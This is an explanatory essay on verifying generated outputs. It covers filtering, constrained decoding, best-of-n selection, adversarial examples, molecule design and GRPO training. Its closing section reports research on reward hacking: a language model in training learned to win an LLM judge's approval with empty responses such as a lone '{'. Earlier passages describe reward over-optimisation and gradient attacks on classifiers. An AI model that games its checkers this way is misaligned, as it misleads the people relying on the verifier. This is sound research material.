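That share may not stay fixed when the generator changes. Iyengar found that across 17 models, HumanEval's original tests accepted from 1.5% of wrong programs for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the finding that weaker models' accepted programs are more often wrong, because that rate is a share of accepted programs and so also depends on how many wrong programs the model writes. Suppose a strong model writes 90% correct programs and the tests accept 31% of its wrong ones. About 3% of its accepted programs will then be wrong. For a weak model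 that writes 10% correct programs and has 1.5% of its wrong ones accepted, the figure is about 12%.

False rejections matter most when there are few attempts. In data on coding agents that Iyengar analysed, a single attempt fixed 32.5% of software issues. Discarding attempts that a model-based checker scored below 0.5 cut this to 25.1%, because the checker rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no second try. With many candidates, a system can lose some good ones and still have others to choose from, and *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) recommends favouring precision over recall as the number of samples grows. Iyengar advises using a small labelled trial to choose the number of attempts and the strictness of the checker. Choices made this way came within 0.8 points of the best possible, while every fixed rule he tried lost at least 2.5 points in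 some setting.

### Constraining each token instead

Filtering wastes the work that went into rejected outputs. Constrained decoding instead applies the rule each time the language model chooses a token (a word or part of one). It removes every token that would make an acceptable output impossible and rescales the probabilities of the others. If the rule can be checked at each step, every finished output satisfies it.

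Constrained decoding, however, changes the proportions in which the accepted outputs appear. Suppose someone asks for the capital of France in at most two words. The generator answers "Paris" 10% of the time. The other 90% of the time it begins with "The capital", and 1% of those answers stop there while the rest continue into a full sentence. A filter would accept "Paris" in 10% of draws and "The capital" in 0.9%, so 92% of the accepted answers would be "Paris". A constrained decoder would let the generator begin with "The capital" as often as before and then forbid a third word, so it would return "The capital" 90% of the time. Both answers satisfy the rule, but "The capital" is wrong, and the constrained decoder would return it far more often than the filter would.

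The decoder could avoid this if it knew, at each step, how likely the generator was to finish with an acceptable output. Kim and colleagues prove that no efficient token-by-token model can reproduce the filtered distribution in every case, assuming the widely believed conjecture that P ≠ NP. In their construction, the generator writes a hard puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and the rule accepts only correct solutions. A model that matched the filtered distribution would give positive probability only to solvable puzzles. Anyone could then use the model to decide quickly whether a puzzle was solvable, which the conjecture rules out.

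Their own method, GUARD, combines training with filtering. It first trains a second generator to approximate the filtered distribution, then filters that generator's outputs with the original rule. Every output it delivers satisfies the rule, because the last step is a filter. If g is the ideal filtered distribution, a′ the trained generator and g′ what the user receives, then

KL(g‖a′) = KL(g‖g′) + log(1/acceptance rate)

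Neither term on the right can be negative, so training that makes the left side small ensures both that the delivered outputs are close to the ideal and that the filter rejects few drafts. The guarantee covers only what the rule checks. With the tests from the table, 17% of the programs would be bad even if the approximation of g were perfect.

Such savings become necessary when acceptable outputs are very rare. If each of 100 tokens independently had a 90% chance of being acceptable, a whole output would pass about once in 38,000 attempts. Checking each token and redrawing it on failure would take about 111 token draws. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Li, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some tasks, the work needed to filter whole outputs grows exponentially with their length, while the work needed to check token by token grows linearly. The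 checker must be able to tell whether an unfinished output can still be completed acceptably. The paper leaves open what happens when the checker makes mistakes, and how to preserve the distribution.

Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Program Generation Must Prioritize Validity Over Probabilistic Scaling*, argue that programs for quantum computers pose this problem in practice. They estimate that as the number of qubits grows, the share of programs that are valid and compute the right thing shrinks exponentially, and testing what a program computes takes exponentially more resources. They propose that an agent edit a program only in ways that keep it valid. Their estimate assumes a generator that hasn't memorised solutions to the task, so one that has learned useful patterns may do better.

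For common data formats, filtering often works better than constrained decoding. *Good-Enough Structured Generation*, by Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, compared the two on 9,558 real JSON schemas. With GPT-5 nano, constrained decoding produced a valid record for 50.2% of the schemas, in 1.7 seconds on average. Plain filtering produced one for 86% on the first attempt and 94% after up to five retries, in 4.1 seconds. The constrained decoders failed mainly because they can't express every rule in a schema, such as one that makes some fields required depending on another field's value. Returning the validator's error message to the model before each retry helped by 5 to 6 points on the hardest schemas and hardly at all on most others, but the method is then no longer pure filtering, because the message influences the next attempt. The comparison measures only whether a record fits its schema,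 not whether its values are right.

Another way to save work is to abandon a draft as soon as it is certain to fail and start again. This gives the same distribution of outputs as filtering finished drafts, because the checker would have rejected every abandoned draft. In *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni (2026) give a large model examples of a generator's failures and have it write small programs that recognise such drafts. Some of these programs would also reject valid outputs, but only ones that the generator almost never writes. One rejects any TypeScript draft that begins with a blank space, because such drafts from one small model were almost always empty and failed to compile. With a different generator, it could reject good programs.

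### Scores made of value and error

Best-of-n selection, which delivers the highest-scoring of n candidates, needs a score instead of a verdict. A simple model treats each score as the candidate's true value plus an error:

score = value + error

Suppose a candidate's score is the sum of its value and an error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and the same variance. By symmetry, each is expected to make up half of the score, so a candidate that scores 4 has an expected value of 2 and an expected error of 2. If the error variance were four times the value variance, value would be expected to make up only a fifth of the score.

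When true value and error each have a variance of 1, the best-scoring of 100 candidates has an average score of about 3.55 and an average true value of about 1.77. Choosing by true value would give 2.51. The score is about double the winner's true value, but the winner is still much better than a random candidate. A larger batch would improve it further, and with Gaussian errors of this kind, more selection never lowers the expected value.

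Other errors behave differently. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses cases where the true value has an upper limit, as it does when an output is either right or wrong. The result depends on how fast large errors become rare. For example, if 20% of outputs are good, and good outputs are worth 1 and bad ones 0, then a good output that scores 10 has an error of 9 and a bad one has an error of 10. The probability of an error of 9 divided by the probability of an error of 10 multiplies the odds that the output is good, just as passing a test does. The table compares three error distributions: the Gaussian, the Laplace, which has a thicker tail, and the Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom, which has the thickest.

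| Score | Good share, Gaussian error | Good share, Laplace error | Good share, Student-t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 40% | 43% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 40% | 27% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 40% | 21% |

If the scoring errors are Gaussian, an error of 10 is thousands of times rarer than an error of 9, so a score of 10 almost certainly belongs to a good output. With Laplace errors, each extra unit is rarer by the same factor, about 2.7, and higher scores stop being informative. With heavy-tailed Student-t errors, an error of 100 is nearly as common as an error of 99. A score of 100 then gives almost no information about the output's quality, and selecting only outputs with such scores would do little better than choosing at random.

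Gaussian errors are also unsafe if they vary more among bad outputs than among good ones. The highest scores then come mostly from bad outputs, and Gui and colleagues show that best-of-n can do worse than choosing at random. In one of their simulations, such errors made larger batches harmful even though the scorer ranked 83% of pairs correctly. This matters for exploits because a checker may mark most bad programs correctly yet give an extreme score to the few that trigger one of its faults.

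### How far best-of-n can shift the outputs

Best-of-n depends only on the ranking of the scores, so we can calculate its effect on the generator's distribution without knowing what the scores mean. Let u be the share of the generator's outputs that score below a given candidate. For a single random draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, but for the best of n draws it has density n·u^(n−1), which concentrates near 1 as n grows. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% about half the time.

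The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density, taken over winners. The logarithm is log n + (n − 1) log u, and for the winner of n draws log u averages −1/n. The divergence is therefore

log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 100 this is 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats. It is exact when no two outputs tie and an upper bound when some do. With the pass-or-fail tests from the table, most of the 100 candidates tie, and the divergence is only the filter's 1.5 nats. The bound grows by only about 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in n.

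The density also never exceeds n, so best-of-n can't make any kind of output more than n times as common as it is in the generator's own outputs. If one in a million of those outputs is an exploit, exploits can make up at most one in 10,000 of the outputs picked from batches of 100. If 1% are exploits and exploits always score highest, an exploit is picked from 63% of those batches. A small divergence therefore doesn't guarantee safety when the generator already produces exploits at a noticeable rate.

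### Over-optimisation in practice

Builders often take the score from a reward model, which is trained to predict how good an output is. In a widely cited 2022 paper, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied what happens when a system optimises against such a model. According to Gui and colleagues' summary of the finding, the predicted score can keep rising while quality, as judged by people or a trusted reference, falls.

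*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) formally defines this turning point as the "hacking threshold", beyond which further selection distorts the outputs without improving their true quality. For best-of-n, the threshold is a value of n, the number of candidates. The paper proves that, under certain conditions on the scores, true quality has a single peak as selection gets stronger. A builder with reliable labels can therefore search for the peak by increasing n until quality drops.

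Gui and colleagues' tests of 13 reward models give some evidence of how often real scorers have such a peak. The tests used a public collection with 32 responses per prompt, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. In 59 of the 65 model-task combinations, the top-scoring eighth of responses were correct at least as often as the whole pool. The six exceptions all involved short Python programs. One reward model did best with two candidates and had lost 5.9 percentage points of correctness by 32. Three others did worse with any selection than with a random candidate, losing 7.6 to 17.1 points.

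In a separate test with 256 answers per mathematics problem, the result depended on the set-up. When a reward model called Tulu was given only the answers, the accuracy of its picks peaked at four candidates and had fallen 6 points by 256. When it was also given the questions, accuracy showed no statistically clear fall. Replacing the question with a placeholder didn't reproduce the fall either, so the prompt's format may have contributed as much as the missing question.

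A scorer that works well on one kind of task can also be a poor choice on another, even when no peak appears. Iyengar evaluated a score that combines many weak checkers. On MATH-500, picking the highest-scoring of 4 to 64 candidates gave a correct answer 86% to 93% of the time, against about 81% for filtering with language-model judges. On GPQA, the same method was correct about 43% of the time, less often than filtering with a single call to a judge.

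Combining several reward models reduces over-optimisation but does not eliminate it, according to earlier research reviewed in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026). That paper proposes pessimistic selection with a single reward model, which requires no retraining. A simpler remedy is to limit n, the number of candidates. Gui and colleagues chose the limit using one half of the data and tested it on the other half. In the six problem cases, it raised correctness by an average of 9.2 points compared with always using 32 candidates. The method needs outputs with trustworthy labels. Ordinary ranking accuracy identified the problem cases almost as well as Gui and colleagues' own measure.

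A limit chosen this way applies only within the range of the data. A fault that affects the top 0.1% of scores will have little effect until a batch contains about 1,000 candidates. A rise in correctness up to 32 candidates is therefore not evidence that the rise will continue to 10,000.

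## Searching directly for accepted outputs, and how adversarial examples arise

Best-of-n selection can only choose among outputs the unchanged generator produces. Direct search can go much further because each new candidate builds on the improvements in earlier ones.

Suppose an output consists of 100 yes-or-no choices, the generator makes each one at random, and the score counts how many match a hidden pattern. The generator would match the whole pattern about once in 10^30 attempts. A search that starts with 50 matches, flips one random position at a time and undoes every flip that lowers the score would match the whole pattern after about 450 checks on average. The best of 450 independent random candidates would typically match about 65 of the 100 choices.

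The search depends on the checker giving partial credit for incomplete patterns. If the checker scored everything but the complete pattern the same, the search would have no signal to guide it and would do no better than guessing.

Random change followed by selection works with any checker that returns a score. Gradient search is much faster, but it needs a checker whose score varies smoothly with the input, such as a neural network. The gradient lists how much the score would change for a small change in each coordinate of the input. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, computes the whole list in one pass, whereas mutation tries changes one at a time. Neither kind of search involves an intention to deceive, unlike an agent that aims at a grader's approval.

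### Small changes that add up

A linear scorer multiplies each coordinate of the input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it has 1,000 weights, each either 0.1 or −0.1, and a search can move each coordinate up or down by 0.01. The search raises the score most by increasing the coordinates with positive weights and decreasing the others. Each change then adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 to the score, and all 1,000 together add 1.0.

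If the direction of each change is random, most of the contributions cancel. Their total is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 0.001 × √1,000, or about 0.03. Even the best of a million random combinations of changes would raise the score by only about 0.15. A generator that proposed random combinations would find the best possible one about once in 10^301 attempts, while a gradient search determines it directly from the signs of the weights.

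*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general formula. With n weights of average size m and a change of ε per coordinate, the directed change moves the score by εmn, while a random one moves it by roughly εm√n. The directed change therefore moves the score about √n times as far, which is about 32 times for 1,000 coordinates and about 390 times for the 150,000 numbers in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

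Whether a shift of 1.0 matters depends on how widely ordinary scores vary. Suppose the coordinates of ordinary inputs vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer accepts anything above zero. Ordinary scores then have a standard deviation of about 3.2, and shifting every score by 1.0 towards the threshold would reverse about a quarter of the verdicts. With 150,000 coordinates, the standard deviation is about 39 and the shift is 150, which would reverse nearly all of them. These figures don't carry over directly to real images, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph aren't independent, but they show why a scorer with many inputs can be fragile even though each weight is small.

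The example shows how a change too small to notice in any one coordinate can reverse a decision that random noise of the same size would not affect. The same change works on many inputs because a linear scorer uses the same weights for every input. In a nonlinear network, the best direction varies between inputs, and the slope can change as an input moves in that direction. The calculation takes the weights as given, so it doesn't explain why training produces weights that respond to patterns people don't notice.

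### Changes to images that people can't see

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a very small change to an image can make a deep network classify it wrongly. They used gradients to search for such changes. A network that had recognised a lion in the original image might label the altered one a library, even though the two could look identical.

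Researchers compared adversarial changes with random noise on images of handwritten digits. The network classified none of the adversarial examples correctly, but it got 51% of the noisy images right, even though the noise made them hard for people to read. Other networks, including some trained on entirely different images, also misclassified many of the adversarial examples.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples occupy tiny pockets scattered everywhere, much as rational numbers lie among the reals, so random sampling almost never hits one. Goodfellow and colleagues disagreed, having found that the wrong label persisted over a long continuous stretch as they moved an image steadily in an adversarial direction. They argued that random sampling fails because it rarely picks a suitable direction. Anyone repairing a checker would have to find and close isolated pockets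 one by one, whereas the errors in a broad region might share a single cause.

Their method, the fast gradient sign method, applies the linear calculation to a nonlinear network. It computes the gradient of the network's error once, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the error. For a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s, this is exactly the worst possible change of that size. With ε at a quarter of the range from black to white, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, though people could still read the digits easily. A nonlinear network for all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of images altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

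Adding more networks gave little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the predictions of twelve networks with different random starting points and training image orders. The group still misclassified 91.1% of images altered to fool all twelve together, and 87.9% of images altered to fool only one. A second checker with independent errors helps a filter, but a search against both looks for inputs on which both fail, and networks trained for the same task evidently share many of these.

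### Images evolved for acceptance

Adversarial examples of this kind start from a real image, but Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, started from random images. For each label, their evolutionary algorithm kept the image to which a network had so far assigned that label with the most confidence. It repeatedly picked one of these images, altered it at random and ran the network on the result. If the network assigned any label with more confidence than before, the new image replaced the old one for that label.

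On handwritten digits, each run needed fewer than 50 generations to produce images that the network labelled with at least 99.99% confidence. These looked like static to people. The researchers then used ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. When the algorithm altered pixels separately, the median confidence was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes reached 99%. A different image encoding, which favours regular patterns such as stripes and symmetrical shapes, raised the median to 88.11% in a quarter as many generations. Most of these images were still unrecognisable.

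The pattern-based generator could have produced recognisable pictures. On a website called Picbreeder, people had used the same encoding to breed images by choosing the ones they liked, and some of the results clearly depicted objects. The network's label for a picture was often related to the name its human breeder had given it. Neither the generator nor the checker made recognisable images impossible, but the search mostly found unrecognisable ones when it selected images by the network's confidence instead of people's choices.

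The evolved images contained recognisable features of their target classes. The one for "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the one for "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues explain that evolution needed only the features that distinguish a class from the others, and didn't have to assemble them into an object. Many images repeated a feature many times, and removing some of the copies usually lowered the network's confidence slightly. A search against a test suite finds the program that prints a constant in much the same way, by supplying only what the rule checks.

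A search isn't always necessary. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to a digit classifier, and it gave some digit a probability above 50% in 98.35% of cases. But none of those mistakes were 8s, and in a similar test, a classifier of small photographs labelled none of the noise "aeroplane". Taking a single gradient step from random noise produced an "aeroplane" in 24.7% of attempts, so a handful of attempts was usually enough.

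### Robustness after a decade of work

Researchers have since made image classifiers much harder to fool, mainly by training them on adversarial examples. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures progress by attacking each classifier with AutoAttack, a set of four search methods. The attacks are allowed to change each colour value only slightly, for instance by up to 4/255 of its range on ImageNet.

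*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested classifiers from this leaderboard on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. One mid-ranking model, trained specifically to resist adversarial changes, labelled 75.0% of the original photographs correctly, but only 53.6% after AutoAttack had altered them.

Results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, suggest that current methods won't match human performance soon. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates that doing so would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors, even with unlimited training images. The estimate extrapolates from much smaller training runs and assumes that methods don't improve.

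In the same paper, people labelled only about 90% of the attacked images correctly. The attack had changed the other images so much that the original label no longer fitted, so a classifier that labelled them differently wasn't necessarily wrong. A benchmark that counts every changed label as an error therefore overstates the problem a little.

According to *Auto-ART* (2026), the creators of AutoAttack re-evaluated more than 50 defended models and found that most of the original evaluations had overestimated robustness by more than 10 percentage points. Resistance to one kind of change doesn't guarantee resistance to others. *Auto-ART* cites a comparison of 16 models under nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths, in which worst-case accuracy fell below random guessing.

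For output rules, the main limitation of these benchmarks is that every attack has to stay close to a correctly labelled photograph. A generator that searches for acceptance can usually produce outputs very far from any good one, as Nguyen and colleagues' images were, and accuracy under small changes gives no assurance about what it will find there.

### Why classifiers have these errors

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to linearity. Designers build networks from parts that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train, but this also lets small changes to the input add up. Their evidence includes the success of the one-step attack and the nearly linear rise in the scores for wrong labels as the change grows. Linearity could also explain why different networks make the same mistakes, if each resembles the linear classifier that the same data would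 produce. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time.

A network whose units respond only to inputs near a particular point still misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial digits, but with an average confidence of 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. Such a network resembles an allowed list, and it likewise fails to recognise good examples that vary in ordinary ways.

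*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges the linear explanation of adversarial examples. Many networks divide the input space into regions and are exactly linear within each one, so the linear calculation would be exact if an image and its adversarial version lay in the same region. The paper found that they lie in different regions, and that a path in the adversarial direction typically crosses more boundaries than one in a random direction. It concludes that the assumption behind the linear explanation is false. This rules out the strict version of the explanation, but the slope may change only a little at each boundary, in which case small effects would still mostly add up.

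Another explanation is that training sets contain too few examples near the boundaries between classes, so a network's behaviour there is largely down to chance. Nguyen and colleagues found some support for this. Their evolved images got unusually low confidence for dogs and cats, which are heavily represented in ImageNet, and the network may have learned those animals more thoroughly. They also suggest that the confidence could be low because ImageNet has many similar breeds. Since the probabilities must sum to one, the network would split its confidence among several terrier breeds when an image resembles one of them.

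A lack of data can't easily explain why networks agree in their errors. If the errors came from a limited sample, networks trained on different samples should make different ones. The CIFAR-10 estimate is also evidence against a simple shortage of data. It puts human performance out of practical reach even with unlimited images, so more data may help but not be enough.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that classifiers rely on patterns that predict the label but people don't use. They define a feature f as a function that turns an input x into a number, and write the correct label y as +1 or −1. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, which means it tends to point to the right label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an adversary makes the worst permitted change to each input.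 A useful, non-robust feature helps on ordinary inputs, but an adversary can reverse its link to the label.

A feature can be both highly reliable and easy to reverse. Suppose each of 1,000 coordinates equals 0.005 for one class and −0.005 for the other, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each coordinate alone is a weak guide to the class, but averaging all 1,000 reduces the noise to about 0.0016, so the sign of the average gives the correct class 99.9% of the time. If an adversary lowers every coordinate of an input from the first class by 0.01, a fifth of the noise's standard deviation, the expected average moves from 0.005 to −0.005 and its sign is wrong 99.9% of the time.

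To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. For each image, they chose a target class, altered the image slightly so that an ordinary classifier would assign it to that class, and relabelled it with the target. A picture that a person would still see as a dog might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

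In one version, each image got a random target class. In the other, every image of a given class got the same target, so all the dogs might be labelled as cats. A classifier that learned from the visible content of this second set would label real dogs as cats and do worse than chance on the test.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
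| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, one target per class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Chance accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%, so the new classifiers must have learned something from the alterations that also holds for ordinary images. With random targets, part of the accuracy could come from visible features that the alteration slightly strengthened, and Ilyas and colleagues cite a replication that measured a small effect of this kind. This effect can't explain the 43.7%, because in that case the visible features point to the wrong class.

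They also did the reverse and built a training set that kept mainly the features a robust classifier relies on. A classifier trained on this set in the ordinary way was considerably resistant to attack, although the set contained no new images and less information than the original. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that vulnerability comes only from a shortage of data or from the training method.

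The title of Ilyas and colleagues' paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, overstates the evidence. They acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new classifier learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the non-robust patterns should be called useful. It argues that if they were as useful as natural features, a model should be able to learn good general representations of images from them, not only how to assign labels.

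The explanations are partly compatible. In the numerical example, the best classifier is linear, and its vulnerability comes from small changes that add up. More data wouldn't help, because it would only confirm that the average is an excellent predictor. The feature explanation adds that training would favour such a classifier because it rewards accuracy alone.

The same reasoning may explain why a learned judge can become more accurate on ordinary outputs without becoming harder to exploit. Part of its accuracy may come from patterns that accompany good outputs when the generator is working normally, but that a search can also produce in bad outputs.

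### Molecules and proteins that only score well

Chemists looking for new drugs face a similar problem without an adversary. Making and testing a molecule is slow, so design programs often rely on a docking score, a computer's estimate of how strongly the molecule would bind to a target protein. A search can score thousands of candidates before anyone makes or tests them in a laboratory.

*Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024) ran such a search with docking as the only objective, to show what goes wrong. The best-scoring molecules were greasy, with many carbon atoms. Such molecules tend to dissolve poorly and bind to many proteins besides the target, so a high docking score is a bad guide to their value as drugs. *FSscore* (2023) describes a search for molecules that bind to a dopamine receptor that also produced greasy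 structures, full of linked rings.

When missing requirements are added to the score, the search can exploit these too. *FSscore* compared two measures of how easily a chemist could make a molecule. With an established measure, many designs contained implausible chains of carbon rings, and 17% of the designs matched compounds in a commercial catalogue. With the paper's own measure, adapted to this kind of molecule, 40% matched. The second search reached somewhat lower docking scores, as one would expect if some of the high scores had come from molecules that were hard to make.

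Building a requirement into the generator can work better than rewarding the generator for meeting it. *Hit and Lead Discovery with Explorative RL and Fragment-based Molecule Generation* (2021) presents a system that assembles molecules only from fragments on a chosen list. For comparison, the researchers gave an existing design program a reward that combined the docking score with half a point for each chemical filter that a molecule passed. For all three target proteins, that program found fewer promising molecules, and its best docking scores were worse, than when it was rewarded for docking alone. The researchers conclude that balancing several objectives is harder for a search than obeying a fixed constraint. The fragment list is a form of allowed list, so it excludes any good molecule that needs a missing fragment.

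Proteins add a further difficulty, because the scorer is often a neural network trained on a limited set of measured sequences. Most possible sequences don't fold into a stable shape, and the training data contains nothing like them. Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, use a curve with two peaks to illustrate what can go wrong. They trained a network on noisy points from only half of the range. Beyond that half, its predictions kept rising while the true curve fell to zero, so a search for the highest prediction would have ended where the true value was lowest.

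### Keeping the search near known examples

Brookes and colleagues' remedy is to ask for designs that are both likely to reach the target and similar to known examples. They first fit a generative model to the known examples, which gives a probability P(x) for any design x. This is the prior. The scorer supplies P(target | x), the probability that x reaches the target. Bayes' rule combines the two:

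P(x | target) = P(target | x) × P(x) / P(target)

This is the distribution that a filter produces, with a probability of acceptance in place of a definite verdict. One could therefore sample from it by drawing designs from the prior and filtering them. In practice the target is usually far beyond anything in the known examples, so almost every draw would fail. Conditioning by adaptive sampling approaches the target in stages, with a second generative model that it keeps refitting:

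1. Draw a batch of designs from the current search model, which starts as a copy of the prior.
2. Set a provisional target at a high percentile of the batch's predicted values, and never lower it.
3. Weight each design by its probability of reaching the provisional target, multiplied by the ratio of its probability under the prior to its probability under the search model.
4. Refit the search model to the weighted designs and repeat.

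The ratio in the third step holds the search back. Suppose the scorer gives one design a 90% chance of reaching the target, but the design is 1,000 times less probable under the prior than under the search model. Its weight is 0.0009, while a familiar design with a 10% chance and a ratio of 1 has a weight of 0.1, over 100 times as much. Without the ratio, each round would start from wherever the last one ended, and nothing would draw the search back towards sequences that the scorer can score reliably.

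Brookes and colleagues tested the method on proteins that glow. They needed a true brightness for every sequence a search might propose, so they fitted one model to real measurements and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained scorers of a different type, including single networks and ensembles of five and 20, on 5,000 sequences from the dimmest fifth. They gave each of eight search methods a budget of 10,000 sequences.

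The three methods without a prior found sequences with high predicted brightness but low true brightness. *Design by adaptive sampling* (2018) had introduced one of them, the team's own earlier method, which assumes that the scorer is correct on average. Conditioning by adaptive sampling reached the highest true brightness of the eight methods. The result would be stronger if a laboratory had made the proteins, because the true brightness was simulated with a smooth model, which may be easier to optimise than real brightness.

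This protection can fail when the scorer is overconfident and the target is ambitious. A scorer with wide uncertainty gives familiar designs some chance of reaching even an ambitious target, so they keep a reasonable weight. An overconfident scorer might give a familiar design a one-in-a-billion chance and a strange one a 90% chance. Even if the strange design is a million times rarer under the prior, the formula then makes it about 900 times as probable as the familiar one. The method therefore needs either a scorer with accurate uncertainty estimates or a target modest enough for familiar designs to reach.

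It also needs a prior that gives low probability to bad designs. Nguyen and colleagues hoped that a model of natural images would give fooling images low probability. Goodfellow and colleagues tested one classifier that also modelled its inputs, and it still misclassified 97.5% of adversarial digits. They note that another kind of generative model might do better. Brookes and colleagues mention similar faults in some generative models, though they saw none in their own experiments.

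Some methods limit the search using the scorer's confidence instead of a prior. *Confidence is the key* (2026) does this in a search for peptides (short chains of amino acids) that can pass through cell membranes. It rewards a design more when the predictor can confidently classify it as permeable. The version with partial rewards produced the fewest distinct valid molecules on average, but the most confident predictions of permeability. The same predictor guided the search, so its predictions don't show that more of the peptides would pass through membranes.

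A search that stays near known examples can miss the best design even when everything works as intended, because that design may be unlike any of them. If a familiar design has a 1% chance of reaching the target, a design that is more than 100 times rarer under the prior will always rank below it, even if the scorer correctly gives the rarer design a 100% chance of success.

*Exploring Chemical Space with Score-based Out-of-distribution Generation* (2022) gives some idea of how large this drawback is. Its molecule generator has a setting that controls how far it moves from its training data. Adding this setting improved the docking scores of its best new molecules by 0.5 to 1.1 kilocalories per mole on five target proteins. But greasy, useless molecules can also get good docking scores, and the further a search moves from known molecules, the less anyone knows about how the molecules it finds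 would behave. Some of the improvement may be real, and some may be error that a prior would have kept out. Only laboratory tests of molecules from both versions of the generator, with and without the setting, could separate the two.

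## Training the generator on the rule's verdicts

Conditioning by adaptive sampling repeatedly refits a generative model to the designs that scored well. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does something similar to a language model, with thousands of prompts in place of a single design target. A widely used algorithm for it is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which works as follows:

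1. Take a batch of prompts and have the model write a group of responses to each one, for example eight.
2. Run the checker on every response and give a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. Compare each reward with the average of its group. The result is the response's advantage.
4. Adjust the model's parameters so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to its size.
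5. Repeat with new prompts and the adjusted model.

In the standard version, which Gupta and Joshi set out in their survey, the advantage is also divided by the spread of the group's rewards:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one response in a group of eight passes, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.354. The accepted response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.354, or about 2.47, and each rejected one gets −0.35. If seven pass, each accepted response gets 0.35 and the rejected one gets −2.47.

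| Responses accepted (of 8) | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A wrong answer that the rule accepts gets the same advantage as a correct answer would, but its effect depends on the other responses in the group. On a problem that the model can't solve, an exploit may be the only response that passes, and the update then strongly favours it. If the other seven responses are correct and pass, and the exploit passes too, all eight rewards are equal and the group has no effect on the model.

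In an idealised version of this process, each update would multiply a response's probability by a factor that depends only on its verdict. Accepted responses to the same prompt would then keep their relative proportions, as they do under a filter. Training on the tests from the table of 1,000 programs would end with 19 good programs for every 4 bad ones, an error rate of 17%, the same as the filter's.

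Real training can end much further from the intended property because a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Learning to answer with a stock phrase can raise the model's reward on every problem where the checker accepts that phrase, whereas learning to solve one problem may help only a little with the next.

### Which exploit a model finds first

A checker can have many faults, and a model in training may exploit one, several or none of them. Lyu and colleagues tested whether the first exploit can be predicted before training. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Another language model judged each answer against the reference, and its verdict was the only reward. A separate rule-based check recorded which answers were correct, but training did not use its results.

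The team tracked 14 kinds of empty response that judges sometimes accept, including a lone "{", the opening "Thought process:" and a bare claim that the answer is correct. For each one they calculated its exposure, the number of times per training step that they expected the model to write it and the judge to accept it:

exposure = responses per step × share of responses with the pattern × judge's acceptance rate for the pattern

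In one run, the starting model wrote a lone "{" in 2.46% of its responses, and the judge accepted it on 69% of problems. With 256 responses per step, that gives an exposure of about 4.3 accepted responses per step. The judge accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of problems, but the model wrote it in only 0.66% of responses, so its exposure was about 1.5. The model exploited "{" first, at step 40, although someone who had tested only the judge would have expected "Thought process:" to be the bigger risk.

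Lyu and colleagues made these patterns far more common than they would normally be. Before any intervention, the model produced one of the 14 in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so they fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing about a quarter of them with the empty responses. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The team rotated these shares between starting models, regardless of how often the judges accepted each pattern, which let them separate the effect of a pattern's frequency from that of its acceptance rate.

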